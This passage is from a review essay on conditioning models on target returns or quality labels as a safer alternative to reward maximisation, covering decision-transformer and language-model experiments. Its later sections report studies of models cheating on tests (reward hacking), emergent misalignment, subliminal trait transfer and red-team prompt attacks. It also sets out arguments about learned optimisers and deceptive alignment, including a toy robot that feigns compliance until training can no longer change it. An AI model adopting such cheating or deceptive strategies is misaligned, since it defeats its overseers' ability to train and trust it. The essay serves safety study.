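If nobody in the data reached the target, the formula for the conditioned policy divides zero by zero. A network still produces an action, but the action depends on how the network extrapolates, not on what any demonstrator did. The safety bound also fails, because 1/q sets no limit when q is zero. This situation is not unusual, as very high targets are standard practice in evaluations of these models, according to Yang and Zhang.

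Chen and colleagues varied the target return across a wide range and found that the actual return rose with it in every task. In Pong and two of the robot tasks, the two matched almost perfectly. In Seaquest, the model beat the best recorded score when given a higher target. This is real extrapolation, but all the scores are around 3% of a professional's or less, so the model's play was still very weak. Brandfonbrener and colleagues judge that the best recorded attempts set a basic limit on the method, and experiments with plain conditioning are mostly consistent with this.

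More recent tests cast more doubt on whether behaviour follows the target at all. Yang and Zhang set targets from the bottom to the top of the benchmark's range, ran each model 30 times per target, and measured the typical gap between the target and the actual score, using the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. The table gives averages over nine robot datasets. QT and QCS are decision transformers with an added value function, a network that estimates the return each action will lead to. Q-ALIGN DT is Yang and Zhang's own method.

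| Method | Best score | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

A model can miss a target score because it does not respond to the target or because it cannot reach it. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one set of recordings comes entirely from a single policy of medium skill. The decision transformer's best score on that set is 42.6, and its typical miss is 29.2. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 42.6 would have a typical miss of 29.8. A model that hit every target up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on higher targets would have a typical miss of 25.1. The actual figure is much closer to 29.8, which supports Yang and Zhang's observation that the model barely responds to the target in this task.

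Chen and colleagues reported an almost perfect match between target and achieved returns for HalfCheetah, but they used more varied recordings and targets only up to about 50. A model trained on a single level of skill has no examples of poor or excellent play to imitate, so its training gives it little basis for changing its behaviour with the target.

Insensitivity to the target is a serious safety defect. A moderate target offers no protection if the target doesn't affect the model's behavior, and a developer who tests only high targets might not notice the problem.

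Q-ALIGN DT addresses this by training a value function alongside the policy. During training, it shifts the target up or down, checks whether the estimated value of the chosen action moves in the same direction, and penalizes the network if it moves the wrong way. The method typically misses its target by about half as much as the plain decision transformer, and it can also reach higher scores. On the HalfCheetah recordings from the medium policy, it scores 65.3, compared with 42.6 for plain conditioning.

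The target return can also be used to control the model's behavior. Yang and Zhang took a model trained on ordinary HalfCheetah recordings and used the target return to make the robot run at requested speeds, a task the model had not trained on. Its average return was −142, compared with −765 for the decision transformer (higher is better).

But the same paper proves that, if the recordings cover every possible action, the policy converges on the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without limit. At extreme targets, the improved method is therefore a reward maximiser and will favour any action whose value the network overestimates. Moderate targets give developers better control than plain conditioning does, but evaluators usually enter the largest possible number and so get the reward maximisation that conditioning was supposed to avoid.

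### Conditioning on a limit to harm

A developer who can measure a harm can condition the model on it directly. The *constrained decision transformer* includes two numbers in its sequence, the return still to come and the cost still to come, where a cost might be a collision or a step inside a hazardous area. The user asks for a high return and a low cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on 34 simulated tasks from SafetyGym and BulletSafetyGym, where robots must avoid hazards or keep to speed limits, and from MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

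Each pair of numbers below gives the average return, on a scale set by the worst and best recordings, and the average cost as a multiple of the limit. The last column gives the number of tasks where the average cost was over the limit.

| Method | SafetyGym | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 0.55 / 3.40 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 27 of 34 |
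| Cloning only safe attempts | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 6 of 34 |
| BCQ-Lag (value-based, with a cost penalty) | 0.58 / 3.59 | 0.73 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 26 of 34 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 11 of 34 |
| RCDT (Bai and colleagues' method) | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 5 of 34 |

Conditioning earned almost the same return as cloning the whole dataset, with between a quarter and a half of the safety cost. It was also much safer than the penalised value-based method, although some other methods designed for safety had even lower costs. A user could set a different cost limit for the same trained model by changing one number.

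The constrained decision transformer was unreliable, exceeding the cost limit in a third of the tasks. In the worst of them, where a simulated car has to drive in a circle, its cost was 3.45 times the limit. Training teaches the model to match the requested cost, whereas a safety limit only requires the cost not to go above it. Filtering out the unsafe attempts before training led to fewer violations but much lower returns.

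Bai and colleagues extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem to explain the failures. If a share α of the demonstrators achieved exactly the requested combination of return and cost, the gap between request and result is at most proportional to

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is again the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome and H is the number of steps. High returns and low costs are often each common but rare in combination. If one recording in ten has both, the factor in brackets is 12. If only one in a thousand does, the factor is 1,002 and the guarantee is more than 80 times weaker. As printed, the inequality for cost limits how far the result can fall below the request, when safety needs a limit in the other direction. The same argument should give both, because it works by bounding the chance that an attempt departs from its expected course.

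RCDT reduces the violations by giving more weight to recordings with high returns and low costs, and by adding learned estimates of return and future cost to the training objective. As with Q-ALIGN DT, the improvement comes partly from a value function that the original method lacked. All of these methods can limit only the harms that someone recorded as costs. If nobody counted a broken vase as a cost, only the base distribution protects against breaking one, and that protection is weaker.

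### Learning from new attempts

The experiments so far used fixed recordings. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) let the model collect its own data. They first train it on recordings in the usual way. The model then acts with a target return as input, and its new attempts gradually replace the old recordings in the training data. According to *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the main change to the model is that it outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action, and an entropy term in training rewards variety so that the model keeps exploring.

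Zheng and colleagues report that the method was competitive with the best algorithms of the time on D4RL and gained much more from the online stage than those algorithms did. The method is close to the retraining scheme that the 2022 safety advocates proposed, but without the safeguard of keeping a fixed share of human data. Once the model's own attempts have replaced the recordings, nothing in the training data keeps its behavior close to that of the original demonstrators.

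Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) found in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* that the method also works poorly when the first recordings have low returns. According to their analysis, if the target return is far from the return the model is likely to achieve, training on the resulting attempts does little to bring the model closer to the target. A conditioned model learns how actions vary with the return, but improving on weak data requires estimating how the return would change if an action changed. Standard reinforcement learning provides that estimate, and adding updates from the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 improved the results, especially after poor recordings.

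*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) goes further and fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning updates alone. Training a decision transformer online from the start appears even harder. The 2023 survey found no examples and suggests that the constantly changing data would badly damage the policy. These results complicate the safety case, because researchers who wanted higher scores than the recordings contained kept adding back parts of reward maximisation.

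### Beating every demonstrator at chess

Chess is a better test of what a model can learn from human play because there are huge numbers of recorded games by people at every level. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next character in records of online games. The model never received a target return, but a simple classifier could still estimate the players' skill from the model's internal activity. Karvonen found the direction in that activity that corresponded to higher skill and shifted the activity that way during play, which increased the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

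The gain was largest in games that began with random moves. Random moves look like a weak player's, so an accurate predictor should continue the game weakly. A model trained only to predict therefore already conditions on skill, using the evidence in the game so far, and may be able to play much better than it does by default.

None of this takes the model beyond its demonstrators, but another 2024 paper, *Transcendence*, by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, shows that a predictor can outperform them. They trained transformers on games between players below a maximum rating. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 played at a level of around 1,500, provided they chose their moves at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the likeliest options. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results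 to add up to 1.

Low temperature helps because it averages out the players' errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some position 60% of players find the best move, 20% make one mistake and 20% make another. A model that copies these proportions goes wrong 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it plays the best move 82% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. If this holds in most positions, the model plays better than any of the people it learned from. Each of them blunders sometimes, but they don't all blunder in the same positions, and at low temperature the model nearly always plays the move most of them would choose.

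The vote removes only scattered errors, so it fails when the players share a mistake. If 60% fall into a trap and only 30% play the right move, a model sampled at a temperature of 0.1 falls into the trap 99.9% of the time. A vote also can't find a strong move that only the best player in the data would see. In the experiments, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 outperformed those players, but a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the data.

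Exceeding human performance by lowering the sampling temperature has a safety advantage over setting a higher target return, because it doesn't use the score. Conditioning on a very high return makes rare exploits common, whereas a low temperature makes them rarer. But a low temperature also makes common faults more frequent, so if most salespeople exaggerate, a low-temperature model of salespeople will exaggerate every time.

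A low temperature can also take a model far from human behaviour over a whole attempt, even when each step is the most likely one. If the most likely move has a probability of 60% at each of 40 turns, a player drawn from the data would make all 40 of them about once in 750 million games, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

### Testing for exploits

Samuel Marks, one of the 2022 advocates of conditioning, proposed experiments aimed more directly at safety, including one to test whether conditioned agents discover exploits in games later than agents trained to maximise reward. None of the experiments described above makes that comparison. They measure scores or, in Bai and colleagues' case, costs that the designers had already defined. Most of them also train both kinds of agent on the same fixed recordings, so neither kind can discover exploits by trial and error during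 training.

Conditioned agents that collect their own data can learn slowly, which by itself would delay their discovery of an exploit. A fair test would therefore compare how often the two agents use the exploit once they have reached the same score without it. The test should also cover both fixed and rising targets, since a rising target makes an exploit spread much faster. Qbert would suit the test because it has a known bug, but the agent would have to play it far better than the 2021 decision transformer did.

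## Experiments on language models

Language models are a better test of whether conditioning preserves human norms, because people wrote most of the text these models learn from. Text has no running score like Qbert's, so developers score the training text with a program and put a label such as "good" or "bad" in front of each passage. The model learns to predict all of the text, including the labels. To use it, developers write the "good" label and let the model continue.

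The quality of the labels limits what conditioning can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the sentences in a collection are offensive, and that the scoring program catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 0.2% of the sentences labelled "good" are then offensive, so a perfect model given that label writes an offensive sentence 0.2% of the time. This is a tenfold reduction, but better training cannot lower the rate further without better labels.

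### Good and bad labels

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 3.3 billion tokens, and tried to prevent three kinds of unwanted output:

| Unwanted output | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | the Pile, a large public text collection | a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic |
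| Personal information | the Pile | names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character |
| Badly formatted code | Python files from GitHub | violations of Python's style guide per character |

For each task, they compared ordinary prediction with five ways of using the scores:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | labels each sentence or line as bad | best overall balance of clean output and ability |
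| Filtering | drops documents with a low average score | best or second-best at avoiding unwanted output, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | trains the model to make it improbable | large improvement on offensive language, small on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | gives it exponentially less weight | slight improvement, significant loss of ability |
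| Advantage-weighted regression | as above, but relative to a learned estimate of the expected score | about the same |

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. Reward-weighted regression, which is supervised training towards the exponential rule, did much worse than conditional training, even though the latter used only a two-valued label.

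The researchers also attacked the models with prompts meant to provoke unwanted output. Another language model wrote these prompts over ten rounds, building on the ones that had worked best. On offensive language and personal information, the conditionally trained models still did up to ten times better than the ordinary ones. However, their scores worsened with each round and showed no clear sign of levelling off, so a persistent attacker could probably have made them even worse.

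How much ability the models lost depended on the task. On tests of language understanding, conditional training roughly matched ordinary prediction. On programming problems, it did worse than both ordinary prediction and filtering. The models' output was also slightly less varied. The researchers mainly measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, suggests that this measure exaggerates the loss of ability. GPT-3's text lacks the labels that the conditionally trained models saw in training.

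Adding labels late worked less well. On personal information, where lower scores are better, a model that had labels throughout training scored 0.0013, while models that had them only for the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. One round of attacks also did as much damage to the late-labelled models as ten rounds did to the model with labels throughout.

The same programs labelled the training text and graded the models' output, which weakens these results. If the toxicity classifier misses a kind of insult, the model can learn it as good text, and the evaluation will miss it too. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than thirteenfold.

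The method also selects only weakly, which makes it safer but limits what the experiment can show about high targets. In the invented example, 97% of sentences carry the "good" label. If that share doesn't depend on the preceding text, conditioning on the label can make any sentence at most 1.03 times as common, and any 20-sentence text at most 1.8 times as common. A label reserved for the best 1% of sentences could make each sentence up to 100 times as common. Korbak and colleagues showed that conditioning can remove bad text, which is easier than producing exceptional text without exploiting the score.

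### Safety tags in larger models

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a similar label in models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens. They inserted a warning tag at about 5% of the positions in unsafe passages, chosen at random. To generate text, their program keeps several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and keeps the most probable continuations from the rest. The search therefore avoids text that the model associates with the warning, without the user asking for good text.

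They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and afterwards trained them further on mathematics problems. Such training looks harmless but often weakens a model's refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with at the end:

| Text used in pretraining | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
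| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Unsafe text rewritten with explanations of the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| The complete method, including warning tags | about 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. This supports the original argument for keeping the poor demonstrations and labelling them.

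When the researchers instead added the tags only during instruction training, compliance was about 30%. The timing of the tags may not explain the whole difference, because that model had standard pretraining and so may also have been trained without the rewritten text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models on safe text alone, then added the rewritten and tagged material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the models that received it after 20% or 60% were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the model that never received it was the least safe. With the search that avoids the tag, starting at 0% worked best. A model apparently needs a long time to learn what a label means before the label can control its output. Starting early did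 not obviously reduce ability, since average benchmark scores were 37.2% for the earliest start and 36.1% for safe text alone. The two studies share several researchers and much of their data, so they are not independent evidence.

### Keeping the label separate from the text

A label in the text has to compete with everything else in the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source, an ordinary model's prediction is

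P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text),

where the sum runs over the possible sources. The text determines P(f | text), so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can push the model into writing like a Reddit user. An attacker can use the same effect to push a model towards harmful text. If the developer supplies f, an ideal model no longer has to guess the source and the second factor drops out. A real network may still give the surrounding text too much influence, which may help to explain why the attacks on Korbak and colleagues' models worked.

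Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the label its own input. Their 3-billion-parameter model reads the text in one part of the network and the label, a description of the coming passage, in another. Information passes from the label to the text but never back, so a prompt cannot change the label. The label can specify whether each of 844 features should be present or absent. The researchers derived these features from the internal activity of an existing language model, so they didn't need to decide in advance which qualities would matter.

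They report that this gives stronger control than prompting comparable open models or editing their internal activity, and that it resists attacks that defeat those methods. A smaller version also did better than an ordinary model of matching size and training. But protecting the description doesn't improve its contents, so if a feature stands for text that only looks honest, the model will reliably produce that kind of text.

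### Labels for quality

Some developers use the same technique to make models more capable. In *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates each document on five qualities, such as expertise and accuracy, and writes a short critique. Either the critique or an overall label from "low" to "high" goes in front of the document. Adding these labels to the mathematics and code documents used to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch raised its average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. Its score on one set of school mathematics problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2.

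Models trained with labels but used without them did about as well as models with ordinary training. This matches the theory, since a model without a condition should return to its base distribution. Critiques worked better than the short labels, by 2.6 points on average. The method gave much smaller gains on the carefully selected examples used in instruction training, probably because those examples differ less in quality.

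The amount of detail in a label seems to matter. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that putting detailed quality scores in front of documents let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained normally on 100 billion, while coarse scores had no noticeable effect. Cui and colleagues had good results with only five levels, so the number of levels cannot fully explain why some labels help and others don't.

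Large released models are also trained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts the type, language, subject area and source of each document in front of it during pretraining. These labels help the model predict the text that follows, but they don't condition it on high performance.

### Comparisons with reward maximisation

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the two approaches directly on reasoning problems. It tests return conditioning with the highest possible target, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and *expert iteration*, which generates many answers to each question (96 in this case), trains on the correct ones and repeats. Expert iteration is success conditioning with retraining. All the methods performed about equally well, and expert iteration was best in most cases. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable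 LLM Reasoning* (2024) also describes expert iteration as having matched or exceeded PPO in that study.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) found the opposite with smaller models. A 150-million-parameter model reached 60% on school mathematics problems with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. This is consistent with the slow convergence of repeated conditioning. The paper also suggests that expert iteration may preserve more of the original model's variety.

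Korbak and colleagues also tried penalised reinforcement learning, but left it out of their comparison because it was not competitive with supervised training. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because the method often needs careful tuning.

More recent methods mix the two approaches. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) labels answers with their quality and then trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Without the labels, preference training can teach a model to avoid a good answer only because another was slightly better. Adding them improved results on several instruction-following benchmarks. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) conditions the model on written feedback instead of a number. The model then generates answers as if it had received praise, receives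 new feedback on them and is trained again. This second stage is a form of retraining on successes, so an exploit that earns praise could spread in the way described earlier.

Like the game experiments, these comparisons measure how well the models perform and provide little evidence about how readily each kind exploits a flawed score.

### Correct answers and bad reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes a case where training a model only on good results taught it to cheat, which should not happen if conditioning on good results is safe.

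Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was incorrect. A program could pass the incorrect test only by cheating, for example by checking for that particular input and returning the test's incorrect answer. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

They then sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only the honest solutions, using another model to find the cheats and removing by hand two or three that it had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and final program. They trained one version of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction to cheat still in the prompt. For a second version, they removed the instruction, so that the model appeared to have produced the same reasoning without being encouraged to cheat.

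After training, the model cheated less when the instruction was kept, but when it was removed, the model cheated more than it had before training on new problems of the same kind, even though every training example was honest.

The reasoning provides a likely explanation. Half of the examples mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% recognise that one of them is wrong. In one example, the model considers a workaround for the incorrect test before writing an honest program. Training therefore taught the model to think about passing the tests more often, and thinking about them sometimes leads to cheating. The following invented numbers show how cheating can rise even though training makes the model more honest in every situation:

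| Model | Thinks about passing the tests | Cheats when it does | Cheats when it doesn't | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, if it rarely thinks about the tests | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Before training, if it often does | 50% | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| After training | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |

Cheating rises in a model that rarely thought about the tests and falls in one that already did. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before the training. In every case, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

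The experiment is small, and the researchers confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not try training on the final programs alone, which would show more clearly whether the reasoning causes the effect. They also report that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest examples with it. A commenter pointed out that this comparison is unfair because a model that learns to cheat when told to may not cheat otherwise.

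The result is consistent with the mathematics of conditioning. A perfect model of these examples would never cheat, because none of them contains a cheat. But a model trained on 146 examples has to generalise, and it generalised from the reasoning as well as the answers. The quantilizer bound doesn't help much here, because the base distribution was the behaviour of a model that had been told to cheat.

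### Traits that filtering misses

The examples could also have passed on the tendency to cheat in a way that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that they contained only numbers, and then trained a copy of the original model on them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Number lists from a misaligned model could pass on misalignment in the same way.

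The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models start with the same weights, a small enough training step that moves one towards the other's output also moves it towards the other model in general.

The examples from GPT-4o-mini also affected other models, so Azarbal and colleagues concluded that a hidden signal of this kind could not fully explain their result. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

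Subliminal learning is a greater danger for retraining a model on its own attempts than for conditioning it on human recordings. People don't share a starting point with the network, so their text should not carry this kind of signal. The model's own attempts could carry it, and selecting the attempts with good scores would not necessarily remove it. If an early model has an unwanted trait, its successors might inherit the trait from attempts that look harmless.

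### What the text implies about its author

Supervised training on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

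The model in this experiment showed this kind of failure even though it was trained only to predict examples. Replacing reward maximisation with prediction therefore does not by itself prevent the failure.

One explanation is that the examples changed what kind of author the model was predicting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the author is well-meaning, and that a malicious author is 90 times as likely as a well-meaning one to hide a security flaw. After two examples of hidden flaws, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a malicious author at 89%. If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of author are about equally likely to provide it, so the odds barely change. Real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but this would explain why the same code can have such different effects.

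*Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea as a remedy. The developer describes the bad behaviour in the training prompt, so that the model can attribute it to the prompt rather than to a bad author. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction that called the assistant malicious and evil. When tested without that instruction, the models very rarely misbehaved. The method is closely related to conditional training, since both put a description of the bad text before it during training and omit that description when the model is in use.

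The models had still learned the bad behaviour. Telling them "You are evil" brought it back easily, and telling them that they wrote insecure code brought it back to some degree. Even telling them that they wrote secure code had some effect. A model can therefore associate a label with more than the developer intended, and a harmless prompt that resembles the label may trigger the behaviour. Conditional training has a similar weakness, because the model can generate the "bad" label itself and then continue in the same style. Korbak's thesis describes blocking the label during generation to prevent this.

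The description also has to fit the behaviour. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that an instruction works better in training if it brings out the bad behaviour in the untrained model. Developers can test this with little effort before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour in tests of emergent misalignment, possibly because the untrained models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the most effective told the model to play a villainous adviser.

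Training text about AI systems may also affect the kind of author a model predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This partly supports Hubinger and colleagues' view that predicting AI systems is riskier than predicting humans, although here the risk came from what the text described.

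These experiments suggest a limit to conditioning on success. A label such as "good" identifies which results were good, but not how the writer reached them or what kind of writer would produce them. The model infers both from the text, and those inferences can affect its behaviour in situations the labels didn't cover. In the Qbert archive, a score of 20,000 could come from a brilliant player or from one who used the bug. A network that learns from the players who used the bug might learn only that trick, or it might learn to look for bugs in every game.

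More informative labels could help. A critique like those of Cui and colleagues could state that an honest program came from reasoning about how to cheat. Azarbal also proposes changing the prompts. The model generates its answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and then trains on them under instructions that tolerate it. The reasoning then comes from a model instructed to behave well, and the model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. Both remedies depend on someone recognising the bad behaviour or anticipating it well enough to write the instructions. Neither would reliably stop subliminal learning, where the text contains no sign of the trait that a reader could label.

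## The argument over whether prediction training produces goals

Training examples only partly determine what a network learns from them. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, cheated more after training only on honest programs. More seriously, a network trained only to predict people might come to pursue goals of its own. Conditioning it on excellent results might then be no safer than maximising reward, because its behaviour would depend on those goals and not on what the demonstrators did. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and most of their arguments are about the kinds of network that training tends to produce.

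### Learned optimisers and deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective represented inside the system. A chess engine that compares thousands of lines of play is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Since the definition depends on how a system works internally, two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is an optimiser.

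A *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, is a network that has learned to search in this way through training, without a programmer writing the search. Its internal objective may differ from the one used in training. Evan Hubinger gives an example on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a network learns to solve small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. It may have learned to head for the exit or for the arrow, and no test on the original mazes can reveal which. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a network that had learned to head for the exit would still reach it, while one that had learned to head for the arrow would navigate just as skilfully to the wrong place.

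A network shows *deceptive alignment* when it behaves as training demands only because that serves a different goal later. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Training is meant to make the robot go to corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the robot after each of the first two but not after that. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it never goes there again. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that knew all this would reach B most often by going to A in the first two rounds, so that it appeared well trained.

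Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this to happen:

1. The network's objective must extend beyond the next training update.
2. The network must have some knowledge that training selects it for a particular result, and of what that result is.
3. The network must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can escape.

They argued in 2019 that deceptive alignment was possible, without claiming that it was likely.

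### Three claims about goals

Saying that a predictive model "has goals" can mean several things. For a model trained on chess games, the main possibilities are:

- **It represents other people's goals.** Its internal activity encodes that White is trying to trap the queen.
- **It searches in order to predict.** To predict a grandmaster's next move, it compares possible moves by how well they would work, then gives a high probability to the move a grandmaster would probably find.
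- **It has a goal of its own.** It chooses its outputs for the effects they will have, and predicts accurately only while that serves the goal.

Few people would dispute that a good predictor can represent goals, since chess moves are hard to predict without considering that players want to win. It could also plausibly use search on sufficiently difficult tasks. But a model can search for winning moves without having winning as its own goal. If the player is a beginner, an accurate model gives a high probability to a blunder, even if its search has found a better move. The 2019 definition is ambiguous about whether such a model counts as a learned optimiser, because its search has an objective but the model does not use that objective to choose its final output. The disagreement is mostly about whether a model that searches to make predictions is likely to end up with a goal of its own.

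### The case for worry

People who do excellent work usually plan it, so a model that predicts their work must find some way to reach the same results. The 2019 paper suggests that predicting human behaviour may require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for choosing one option over another. A network that can reason about how people pursue goals could probably use the same mechanisms to pursue goals itself. In their 2023 work on predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues also expect any model that predicts people well to perform some optimisation internally.

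Search is also a compact way to store skill. A general method for finding paths takes less information to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. Training that favours compact solutions might therefore produce the general method, even if the training data contains only one maze.

The advantage grows with the variety of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare a network for N tasks, each of which needs completely different behaviour. If the network can do x bits of search for itself when it meets a task, and building that ability uses up f(x) of the training, the selection applied to each task is

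(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to spread its own contribution over all N tasks, but the network can apply its full search to whichever task it faces. The following example, with invented numbers, takes P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Number of tasks | Bits per task with no search | Best amount of search | Bits per task with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
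| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

In this model, search adds almost nothing when there are two tasks, but with 200 the best use of training is to build only the search. Text from millions of writers covers a wide variety of tasks, which by this model should favour search. But the 2019 paper calls the model a toy, and real writing tasks have much in common, so training does not have to prepare for each one separately. Search also takes time when the network runs, so a network with little computation available for each prediction may do better with rules of thumb. The paper predicts that search is more likely where a system can store intermediate results, as a language model can by writing out its reasoning.

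A model is more likely to use any planning ability it has when it is conditioned on excellent performance than when it is conditioned on average performance. It can predict many of a weak chess player's moves from habits and common mistakes, but to predict a move that only the best players would find, it may have to find the move itself.

None of this gives the model a goal of its own. Those who worry that it will acquire one mostly expect this to happen in later training, and the 2023 paper describes two ways reinforcement learning could turn a predictor into an agent. If developers reward a language model for being helpful, it might at first earn the reward by predicting what a very helpful person would write. Since the reward no longer requires it to predict anyone else, training could remove everything from its model of that person except the planning, which would then choose the outputs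 directly. The second route depends less on where training starts. Specifying exactly the right kind of helpful person may take more information than specifying a planner with a simple long-term goal, which can work out for itself what the developers reward. Training that favours simplicity could then produce the planner.

How easily this could happen may depend on how the network models the many authors in its training data, which is a matter of speculation. If it has a separate routine for each type of person, further training can do little more than choose among them. If it has one general reasoner, with settings for what a particular author knows and believes, further training might set it to an author who knows everything and plans extremely well, and the result could go far beyond anything in the data.

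Some advocates think return conditioning reduces the risk because a decision transformer has to predict players who finish near 2,000 points as well as those who finish near 12,000, and so cannot simply become the 12,000-point player. Reward maximisation trains the whole network towards one kind of behaviour, and becoming an agent that behaves that way may be easier than simulating one. One advocate gave a 45% chance that decision transformers are a much safer way to learn by trial and error. A critic replied that a sufficiently capable simulated agent could try to manipulate the network simulating it, just as a misaligned network could try to manipulate its developers. The critic conceded that the extra layer of simulation might make it harder for such an agent to affect the real world, but would not rely on it.

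### Why prediction may be a safer training goal

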